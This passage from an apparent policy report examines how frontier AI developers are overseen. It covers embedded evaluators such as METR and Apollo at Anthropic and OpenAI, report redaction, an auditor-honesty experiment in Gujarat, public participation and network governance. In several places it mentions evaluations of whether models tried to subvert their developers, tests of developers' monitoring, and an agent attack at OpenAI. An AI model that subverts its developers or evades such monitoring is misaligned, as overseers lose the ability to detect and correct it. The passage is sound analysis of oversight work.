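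METR is the only evaluator in the top tier. Six of its staff have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* notes that Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators station permanently inside large banks. The comparison fits their daily access but not their authority, because a bank examiner works for a regulator with legal powers, and the bank can't choose a different one.

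OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length:

- Apollo is to spend four months, with a team of six, investigating whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers, whether models have tried to do so, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, meaning training in which a model learns from rewards. The two organisations have provisionally agreed on a broader test of the company's monitoring, but not on its scope.
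- Transluce, another research lab, has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended. Both sides intend a further assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, is to help monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them.

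| Term | METR at Anthropic | The four evaluators at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | Anthropic | OpenAI, which in many cases also approves individual team members |
| Scope | Models, risks, incidents and safety practices | A separate, agreed subject for each evaluator |
| Access | Internal systems, much as the company's risk teams have | Selected models, data, records and documents; no access to Slack, the internal messaging system |
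| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo can speak freely only to approved staff |
| Approval of reports | None needed | OpenAI says it does not seek approval over full reports, but Apollo needs confirmation of some information from staff |
| Redaction | Narrow categories, which METR can dispute in public | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion; Apollo can explain the effect |
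| Payment | METR accepts no money from AI companies | The same for METR; the other evaluators' funding differs |

OpenAI's announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also lets the company request delays to publication. A delay can give engineers time to fix a security flaw before criminals read about it, but it can also postpone a warning about a model until after the model's release.

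METR's broader scope at Anthropic is probably its greatest advantage, because its staff can follow a problem from one part of the company to another. An evaluator confined to one training run at OpenAI could describe that run perfectly and miss something worse in the next one. Four narrow studies also leave gaps between them, and thezvi points out that none of the four checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. On the assurance scale, METR's position at Anthropic comes closest to AAL-2. It falls short of AAL-3 because some information about the models' architecture is off limits. Apollo's four months are also long enough for AAL-2, but cover much less of the company.

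The rules on interviews differ almost as much. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that someone switched off a monitoring system for a week. Apollo can publish this if it finds independent evidence, such as a log, or if OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule has a reasonable purpose, because an employee may be mistaken or know only some of the facts. But a reader who learns only that OpenAI declined to confirm a claim can't tell whether the claim was trivial or alarming.

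Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if staff who are not on the approved list contact Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. An engineer who wants to criticise a manager therefore has good reason to stay quiet. METR had proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff.

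METR accepts no payment from either company. It says that it is funded by donations, refuses those from employees of frontier AI companies, and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. It does make heavy use of developers' models for free. Other evaluators have commercial interests. Apollo Research is building a security tool to monitor AI agents, and developers might want to buy it. thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's assessment looks like contract work. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers, so it is acting more as a consultant than as an overseer.

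### Altman's September promise

Sam Altman had promised in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-like access, and critics quickly accused OpenAI of breaking that promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. The magazine's publisher has sued OpenAI, but OpenAI's own announcement supports part of the criticism. In a footnote, the company describes METR's assessment as "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed.

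The most damaging criticism came from former insiders. OpenAI had recently fired three safety employees who were closely involved with METR's investigation of the summer's agent attack. According to thezvi, the stated reason concerned inappropriate sharing of information in an outside safety collaboration. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the investigators, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". The three may judge OpenAI harshly because it fired them, but they knew what earlier evaluators had needed and what they had received. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, the remaining staff may now hesitate to tell evaluators anything without approval.

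OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to people outside the approved list and can seek official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI linking the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord, which fall well short of what Altman had promised.

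The critics are right that the programme does not give evaluators the promised employee access, since they can talk only to approved staff, have no access to Slack and leave after six weeks. OpenAI's stronger defence is that the programme still gives much more access than outside testers used to get, and that a specialist team with a narrow question can sometimes go deeper than a general one. One of the critics, thezvi, considers all four evaluators good choices and thinks their work could be a useful first step.

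### Who controls the report

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed editorial freedom for evaluators in September. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports, citing people familiar with the talks, that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. They feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. The parties also discussed having company employees watch embedded teams as they worked.

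Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before control their own methods and conclusions, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. This policy could help build trust, but it means new evaluators can criticise Anthropic freely only after producing reports that Anthropic approves. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

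METR's report of 5 November on Anthropic shows how much redaction can matter. METR had spent about 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff under an arrangement that Anthropic says is separate from its embedded scheme. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times as fast, and said that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions. The public therefore had to rely on METR's judgement more than METR thought ideal.

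The main finding still appeared, shortly before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public and weeks after its chief executive called for a slowdown. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also said Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". A company with full control of the text would probably have preferred to leave out this criticism.

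Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks METR worried about. This argument is serious, and it gets stronger as the evidence becomes more alarming, because the developer that is accelerating fastest has the secrets that would help others most.

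It isn't clear whether Anthropic could make the same redactions under its new terms. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture as examples of what the company may redact. Evidence about the speed of research doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories, so a dispute over it would test how narrow they are. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving full reports to the company's board and, in some cases, to a regulator, so that someone outside the audit could at least check whether the redacted evidence supports the published conclusion.

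### The Gujarat experiment

The best experimental evidence on how an auditor's incentives affect its honesty comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. The state required many polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit by a private firm, which the plant chose and paid. The auditor measured the plant's pollution and reported the results to the state's pollution control board, which could close plants that broke the limits.

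*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the board, that tested a different system. The researchers randomly selected 233 of 473 plants for the new system, while the other 240 continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Each of the 233 plants was randomly assigned an auditor, who received a fixed fee from a common pool rather than from the plant. Independent technical staff repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, a procedure called a back-check. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

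Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, but back-checks showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems were also less likely to report falsely under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

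Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old rules, a modest improvement relative to the usual differences between plants. Most of the reduction came from the heaviest polluters, which faced the greatest risk of action by the board once it received accurate reports.

A simple inequality shows why the changes could work. An auditor who cares only about money gains from softening a bad report when

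*d* × *V* > *q* × *L*

where *d* is how much an honest report increases the chance of losing the client, *V* is what the client is worth, *q* is the chance of being caught and *L* is the loss from being caught. Suppose a client is worth $5 million, an honest report makes losing it 30 percentage points more likely, and being caught would cost the auditor $10 million. Honesty then costs $1.5 million on average. If only 5% of softened reports come to light, dishonesty costs just $0.5 million, so it pays. Back-checking one report in five would raise that cost to at least $2 million if the checks always exposed a softened report. Random assignment works on the other side of the inequality: an auditor who can't lose the client by being honest has a *d* of zero.

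### What carries over to AI

The inequality still applies when an evaluator charges no fee. Donations remove the fee from *V* but leave the value of future access, which may be worth more to a research organisation. Rumman Chowdhury, a former American science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR takes no fees, but it needs developers to give it access. In the summer of 2026 it investigated the agent attack at OpenAI with Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. Reuters reports that both organisations stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. They also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced their decisions about drafting, editing and redacting.

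A common pool would be fairly easy to copy. Developers could pay into a fund that an independent body controls, or a government could charge them a levy. For audits at AAL-3 and above, Brundage and colleagues want someone other than the audited company to pay. Such funding would matter most for commercial evaluators, since it would matter little for METR unless the body that controlled the money could also guarantee access.

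Random assignment is harder for frontier AI than it was in Gujarat, where any competent firm could measure dust in a chimney. AI evaluators specialize, so SecureBio's biologists can't take over from Goodfire's specialists. Developers would also object to an assigned evaluator who had worked at a rival the month before. A more practical version would let an independent body choose from a short list of qualified teams and let the developer object to a team only for stated reasons.

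Back-checks would work for some AI evaluations. A second team could rerun a test of hacking ability and compare the scores if it had the same model, tools and computing power. A judgement that a model is unlikely to deceive its developer would be much harder to back-check, because no test gives the true answer and experts may disagree in good faith. A second team also needs the developer to grant it access. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the body that oversees accounting firms in the United States. Such an auditor would need powers that only a government can give, as would the commission that would license private regulators under Dean Ball's plan.

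Gujarat also had a regulator throughout, a board that received the reports, could punish plants, and had the authority to take the choice of auditor away from them. Without such a regulator, truthful reports about an AI developer might embarrass it or alarm its customers but would not necessarily lead to a safer model. The experiment also changed several things at once, so it can't show how much good a common pool would do without random assignment or back-checks. A developer that adopted only the cheapest of these reforms could not expect the same results.

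### Too few evaluators

Better rules would still require enough qualified evaluators to carry them out. METR's website lists 27 technical staff, and six METR staff now work inside Anthropic. Placing teams of the same size at OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI would bring the total to 30, more than METR's entire technical staff. Other organisations could supply some of these people, but each developer needs experts in biology, cybersecurity and model behaviour, and few organisations cover all three. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could hire specialists as subcontractors, and that a new accreditation programme could help more auditors enter the field.

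Money seems less of a constraint, at least for the best-known evaluator. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. If a high-assurance audit cost $4 million a year, consistent with the rough estimate of several million, auditing five developers would cost $20 million a year. METR's commitments alone would pay for about three and a half years of these audits. Smaller evaluators may be much poorer, and developers compete for the same experts, offering salaries that a charity can't easily match.

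Rules meant to protect independence and secrecy also reduce the number of available evaluators. The October talks included a proposal to stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for people who move between the industry and auditing. Like the EU's check on experts' recent contracts, waiting periods can exclude some of the people who understand frontier AI best.

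Evaluators also need good security, because one that works with several developers holds secrets that thieves want. A small non-profit therefore has to protect itself against some of the same attackers as a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed its public systems. METR believes no sensitive information was reached in either incident.

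A small team can cover more material if AI does some of the reading. The investigators at OpenAI had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, though they acknowledged that the agents had significantly worse judgement and were significantly less reliable than human researchers. Mother Jones quotes one of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, writing that the agents' outputs were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". Better models may reduce these errors. But the best models belong to the developers under examination, so an evaluator that replaces people with AI agents may become more dependent on the companies it is supposed to check.

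## Civil society and the public: seats, pressure and influence

Most campaigners, charities and ordinary users will never inspect a frontier model, but they can try to influence oversight by taking a seat on a multi-stakeholder body, putting pressure on companies and governments from outside, or giving their views when a developer or legislature asks for them. Somebody else nearly always makes the final decision, so the best evidence of their influence is a change in what the decision-maker did.

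### Internet governance

In 2005 a United Nations working group defined internet governance as the work of governments, the private sector and civil society, "in their respective roles", on shared principles, rules and programmes. The definition leaves open which group decides what.

The working group also proposed four ways of overseeing the internet, one of which would have given a new international council the role that the American government then held. At a summit in Tunis later that year, governments could not agree on any of them. They instead created the Internet Governance Forum, an annual meeting open to all three groups that cannot make binding decisions.

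ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, does make decisions. This Californian non-profit coordinates domain names and signs contracts with the organisations that run endings such as .com. Businesses, engineers, users and governments all have formal roles in it, with different powers. Governments mainly give advice, which the board can reject by a 60% vote even when all the governments agree. Since the United States stopped supervising ICANN in 2016, the groups have been able to jointly remove directors or reject a budget.

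A dispute over the .org ending, which many charities use, shows what outsiders can achieve in such a body. In 2019 the Internet Society, a non-profit, agreed to sell the organisation that runs .org to a private equity firm for about $1.1 billion. Charities protested for months, and California's attorney general urged ICANN to stop the sale. ICANN's board refused its consent in April 2020. The charities had a specific demand, which ICANN's contract allowed it to meet. Pressure from the attorney general, who supervises Californian non-profits such as ICANN, gave the board another reason to refuse.

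Raymond and DeNardis (2015) argue in *Multistakeholderism* that no single multi-stakeholder model runs the internet, because different bodies carry out different tasks under different rules. They use "multistakeholderism" only for arrangements in which several classes of actor share authority under agreed procedures, and they distinguish bodies that give each class similar formal powers from those, like ICANN, that don't. This definition is stricter than the usual one, and the Internet Governance Forum barely meets it because it has so little authority to share.

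The NETmundial Initiative failed because of a dispute over seats. In April 2014, 1,480 people from 97 countries met in São Paulo and agreed on non-binding principles for the internet. ICANN, Brazil's internet steering committee and the World Economic Forum then launched the initiative to put the principles into practice, and planned to give themselves permanent seats on its 25-member council. The Internet Society and other technical bodies refused to join. The organisers dropped the permanent seats, but support never recovered and the initiative ended in July 2016. It had no legal powers or contracts, so it could not survive without the goodwill of the groups it was meant to bring together.

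### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) set up a scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue, and limited both to non-military AI.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. According to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), the UN chose them from more than 2,600 candidates. The Pioneer's *UN panel on impact of artificial intelligence* reports that the General Assembly approved the list by a large majority over strong American objections.

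The panel summarises existing research in an annual report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It can also publish shorter briefs, such as the one in September 2026 on the attack by OpenAI's agents. It has no power to demand models or documents from developers, so it depends on what developers and evaluators disclose. Its work is still useful to governments without their own testing institute. The panel warned in its preliminary report that many countries cannot independently evaluate the most advanced systems, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026).

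The panel's independence is in dispute. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, alleges that the panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The resolution requires members to disclose conflicts of interest, but it neither excludes people who have them nor requires the UN to publish the disclosures. Ties to a donor do not prove that a finding is biased, but outsiders need to know about them to judge the risk of bias.

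The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* puts attendance at more than 3,000 people, including delegations from 163 countries and over 1,000 organisations from industry, civil society and elsewhere. The meeting's formal output was a summary by its two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia.

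The UN collected more than 1,500 written submissions before that summary. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). The co-chairs then reported four areas of emerging convergence, listed in UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*: AI's promise for development, the divides between countries in computing power and skills, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for international cooperation. The second area covers the governments' first priority, but none of the four is mainly about the safety of frontier AI.

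One innocent explanation is that the co-chairs were recording agreement, and states disagree more about safety than about the need for skills and computers. But the co-chairs seem to have interpreted agreement generously on other subjects. They included human rights in the list, although EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) found no mention of human rights in the statements of Japan, Türkiye, or the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries.

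Governments will have a larger formal role in the next Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs must hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. Other groups may contribute but can't vote. The understandings will only inform further discussions and a review of the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. At that review, the General Assembly may also decide whether to continue the panel and the Dialogue.

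Some civil society groups doubt that they have much influence even over the discussion. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) reports that participants at a meeting immediately after the Dialogue asked for more transparency about how the UN shapes its agenda and inputs. Stokel-Walker's *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (2026) reports that a separate UN commission launched that week had more than 40 members, including heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft, but nobody from civil society or academia. The commission cannot make rules either, but its members get regular access to one another, which campaigners lack.

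Stokel-Walker also describes a less visible route to influence. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that hosted that week's summit, is turning its standard for benchmarking AI models into a testing system, and a Chinese state-backed academy leads the work. A benchmark can affect, without any treaty, what governments and buyers count as safe. But influencing one takes years of technical meetings, which companies and states can pay people to attend much more easily than a small charity can.

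### Ratings and whistleblowers

Outsiders without a seat can try to pressure developers into behaving better. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, publishes the AI Safety Index, in which outside experts grade developers. The December 2025 edition graded eight companies on 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company scored above a D for its plans to keep extremely capable AI under control.

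The index grades developers on public information and a questionnaire they can decline to answer, not on inspections, so a developer can improve its grade by disclosing more without becoming safer. The institute also campaigns against the race to build superintelligence, so developers can dismiss it as an opponent. A grade could still affect a developer if customers, recruits or investors cared about it, but there is little evidence so far that one has changed a decision about a model.

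Whistleblowers can supply the inside information that ratings lack. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI soon dropped the practice and released former employees from the agreements. The company competes for a small number of engineers, so it had good reason to care what they thought of its contracts.

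Laws in California, Illinois and the European Union now protect some of these people. EU whistleblower protection has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the AI Office has a channel for anonymous reports. These protections help most when an official can act on the report. An employee who believes that a lawful release is reckless may still have nobody to tell except colleagues and journalists.

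### Campaigns against OpenAI and Anthropic

Civil society's most significant success with a frontier developer was probably helping to keep OpenAI under its non-profit's control. In December 2024 the company proposed to end that control. Charities, former employees and academics asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene. In May 2025 OpenAI said that the non-profit would keep control, and credited discussions with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. The restructuring that the attorneys general accepted that October preserved a safety committee with authority to halt a release. The campaigners didn't get everything they wanted and could not have imposed these terms themselves, but they gave the attorneys general arguments and public support for using their existing powers.

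Advocacy groups also contributed directly to California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework. Three groups, including the youth-led Encode, sponsored the bill, which in California means they helped develop it and build support for it. Legislators still controlled the text, and Governor Newsom could have vetoed the bill.

The campaign against Anthropic in November 2026 was much larger and less specific. On 18 November, the day before the company's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the organisers mainly accused Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while presenting it to investors as a competitive advantage, of dropping its promise to pause, and of lobbying to weaken safety bills.

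The signatories included the Nobel laureate Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reported at least 80 signatories on the first day and no immediate response from Anthropic. By 24 November there were more than 1,000, according to the center's own newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

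Investors bought the shares despite the statement. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the largest share sale on record. The coalition's breadth drew attention but made it hard to agree on a demand, since signatories who want AI built faster and those who want a pause would ask Anthropic for opposite things. The statement urged people to reject the company's "reckless attempt to amass power" but did not name a measure that Anthropic could adopt.

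Twelve days after the statement, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He says no specific incident prompted the decision, according to an AP report, WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the decision proactive. He had been arguing for a slower pace since September, and the delay began in November, so the company may well have decided on it before the statement appeared.

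Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Other news may have contributed, but the rise is some evidence that investors don't always punish a developer for slowing down. If so, public concern could influence how fast developers choose to move by making restraint less expensive, even when a particular petition achieves nothing.

### Asking the public what a model should do

Anthropic tested a more direct form of participation in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public participation in technology. In an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI, they asked roughly 1,000 American adults what rules an AI model should follow. Participants voted online on one another's proposals and could add their own, producing 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes.

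The organisers then had to turn the votes into a list of rules. Software sorted participants into two groups with similar voting patterns and scored each statement by roughly

*score* = *a*₁ × *a*₂

where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the shares of each group that agreed with it. Suppose one group has 800 people and the other has 200. A rule that 90% of the large group and 20% of the small group support has 76% support overall, but it scores only 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. A rule that 60% of each group supports scores 0.36 and ranks higher. The formula protects minorities from being outvoted, but it also favours uncontroversial rules over ones that most people want, and the organisers chose it themselves.

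Anthropic trained one model on the public's rules and another on rules its own staff had written. The two sets overlapped by about half. The models performed similarly on language and maths tests, which was good evidence that public input need not make a model less capable. The model trained on the public's rules also showed less bias on all nine social dimensions that the researchers measured. In 2024 Anthropic added only one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for its Claude models.

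OpenAI tried a different method in 2025. It asked participants to rank alternative answers to difficult questions, then looked for places where their preferences differed from its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The table compares these experiments with citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected people hear evidence and discuss it before making recommendations.

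| Exercise | Participants | Who decided afterwards | What happened to the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | About 1,000 American adults | Anthropic | A trial model, then one new principle for Claude |
| OpenAI's Model Spec survey, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | OpenAI | OpenAI made some changes and postponed or rejected others |
| Belgian citizens' panel on AI, 2024 | 60 randomly selected residents | Belgian and EU policymakers | Non-binding recommendations on EU policy |
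| Irish Citizens' Assembly on abortion, 2016–17 | 99 randomly selected citizens and a judge as chair | Parliament, then voters | Voters repealed a constitutional ban in 2018 |
| French Citizens' Convention on Climate, 2019–20 | 150 randomly selected citizens | The president and parliament | The government adopted some of 149 proposals and weakened or rejected many |

Both developers asked how a model should answer people. They did not ask whether to train a more capable model, how much catastrophic risk to accept or when to stop, which are the decisions that matter most in oversight. A survey suits questions about tone or political balance. Questions about catastrophic risk take longer to explain, so an assembly that met over several weekends would be a better way to ask them.

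### Does participation bring any power?

The main objection to all this consultation is that it makes a decision look legitimate without giving participants any control over it. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply planning scholar Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder" of participation, which runs from manipulation, through informing and consultation, to partnership and citizen control. They argue that AI projects rarely rise above consultation, and warn of "participation-washing", in which organisers invite people to speak but give them no real influence.

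The developers' experiments fit this criticism, because nobody outside the company could insist on a change. A government can disappoint people in the same way. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass on the French convention's proposals "without a filter", but members later graded the government's response an average of 3.3 out of 10. The Irish assembly was also only advisory, but the constitution required a referendum, so voters rather than the government made the final decision.

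A consultation can also change a rule when officials are willing to listen. Brazil's justice ministry put a draft internet law online around 2010 and invited comments on every article. The draft would have made websites remove content after a complaint. Many participants objected that this would encourage censorship, and the ministry changed the text to require a court order in most cases. Congress kept the court-order rule when it passed the law in 2014.

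The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* proposes giving participants a more permanent position. A council of experts and members of the public could hold a seat on a developer's board or have a contract with the company, as the Oversight Board for content decisions has with Meta. An outside body could also hold a "golden share" that lets it stop certain violations of the company's mission. The golden share would bring more power than a single board seat, which can be outvoted, but it would be harder to obtain because the developer's owners would have to give up that power.

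Another problem is that the best-funded groups can present themselves as the voice of the public. A political group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president began in 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI rules. Anthropic gave $20 million in 2026 to a group on the other side. Safety campaigners also have rich supporters. The Future of Life Institute received a cryptocurrency gift worth hundreds of millions of dollars in 2021. Groups that speak for tenants, patients or low-paid workers have nothing comparable. The charities that stopped the .org sale showed that money doesn't always decide the outcome, but it helps determine which concerns get a full-time advocate.

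### Who is missing

People outside rich countries have the least influence on frontier AI. Collective Constitutional AI included only Americans. OpenAI's survey included 1,000 people in 19 countries, but that averages about 53 per country, too few to represent any of them well. An online exercise also excludes the 2.2 billion people who, by the International Telecommunication Union's count, have no internet access.

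Control over the technology is even more concentrated than participation. According to the UN panel's 2025 figures, quoted in The Indian Express' *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*, American institutions produced 59 notable models, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. The United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known clusters and China had 15%. Other governments can speak at the Dialogue, but they have few ways to hold a Californian or Chinese developer to account.

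Attending the meetings costs money, and the UN resolution relies on voluntary contributions to help people from developing countries travel to them. It also tells the secretariat to work within existing resources. The South Centre's *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), a statement from an organisation of developing countries, calls for financing and measurable progress. Without financing, a small country may send one diplomat who covers AI along with many other subjects.

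More seats for governments would only partly solve this. Governments and other groups gave different priorities in their written submissions to the UN, and a ministry that wants data centres may not represent workers who expect to lose their jobs or dissidents who fear surveillance. Sonia Livingstone, a child safety researcher who signed an open letter about the UN commission, told Stokel-Walker that civil society groups working with vulnerable people are the quickest to hear about harm. Those groups could supply information that would not come from a developer's tests or a foreign ministry, but they need a way to get it to someone with the authority to act.

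## Distributed governance: many overseers without one in command

A charity that learns of harm from a frontier model can take its evidence to the developer, an outside evaluator, the EU's AI Office, a state attorney general or the press. None of these has authority over all the others. Supporters of this distributed governance expect one overseer to catch what another misses, while critics expect each to leave the hard work to somebody else.

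### Water, police and Quebec

In 1961 the political scientist Vincent Ostrom and his colleagues Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren described American metropolitan areas as polycentric, because dozens of cities, counties and special districts in each area made their own decisions about services such as water and policing. Many reformers thought this chaotic and wanted a single government for each area. Ostrom and his colleagues replied that formally independent bodies could still work as a system if they competed, made contracts with one another or had some central way of settling disputes. Researchers would have to find out case by case whether they did.

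Elinor Ostrom, who shared the Nobel prize in economics in 2009, did much of that research. In the 1970s she and her colleagues compared large and small police departments that served similar neighbourhoods in cities including Indianapolis, Chicago and St Louis. They found no case in which a large, centralised department did better across their measures. They also found that departments in 80 metropolitan areas rarely duplicated one another's services, but that areas were more efficient when only a few organisations ran the crime laboratories and radio communications.

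This suggests a division of labour for AI. Tests that need classified knowledge or huge amounts of computing power resemble the crime laboratory, and a few well-equipped institutes could run them for everyone. Noticing how a chatbot affects schoolchildren or hospital patients is more like patrolling a neighbourhood. The comparison has a serious limit, because people cannot move out of reach of a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, whereas residents who disliked a town's services could leave, and the town could change its contractor.

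The Canadian economist Gilles Paquet used the term "distributed governance" in the title of a 1997 paper, and reused parts of it in his book *Governance Through Social Learning* (1999). He meant governing through a mix of coercion, market exchange and reciprocity, with the work divided among business, government and civic groups. His chapter *Distributed Governance and Transversal Leadership* argues that when problems change quickly, organisations have to work out their goals as they go. Useful knowledge is scattered among many people, so leaders lose their monopoly on governing. Their job becomes getting others to talk, listening to them and removing obstacles.

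Paquet was writing about the dispute over Quebec's place in Canada, and he wanted the federal government to hand over many of its responsibilities. The chapter argues for that policy but doesn't test it. His approach also needs trust and time for conversation, and both may be lacking when a developer plans to release a model next week. It gives little guidance on who should be able to stop the release.

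### Three ways to run a network

Provan and Kenis (2008), in *Modes of Network Governance*, asked how organisations that can't give one another orders manage to act together. In a shared network, the members run everything themselves. In a network with a lead organisation, one powerful member coordinates the main decisions, as a hospital may do for the clinics around it. Members or a government can also set up a separate office whose only job is to run the network. Provan and Kenis expected each form to work best under different conditions:

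| Form | Trust | Members | Agreement on goals | Need for shared skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Widespread | Few | High | Low |
| Led by one member | Concentrated on the leader | A moderate number | Moderately low | Moderate |
| Run by a separate office | Moderate, with members monitoring the office | A moderate number to many | Moderately high | High |

Shared skills are those the network needs as a whole, such as monitoring quality or settling conflicts. The number of members matters because the number of relationships grows faster than the membership. Six organisations form 15 pairs, and ten form 45. Provan and Kenis thought shared governance would work best with fewer than six to eight members. They also warned that a few members can end up doing most of the work, which frustrates them and gradually pushes the network towards central control.

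The evidence for this theory is thin. Van den Oord, Kenis and colleagues (2023), in *Modes of network governance revisited*, reviewed 184 studies that built on the original paper. They found that only six considered all four conditions, and they called the evidence "small and primarily anecdotal". Kenis also co-wrote the original paper, so this is partly self-criticism. Many of the studies were about health and social work, where the members of a network usually want to help the same patients, whereas overseers of AI deal with companies that may prefer them to find nothing. The four conditions are therefore more useful as a checklist than as a way to predict which network will succeed.

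### The institutes' network and the companies' meetings

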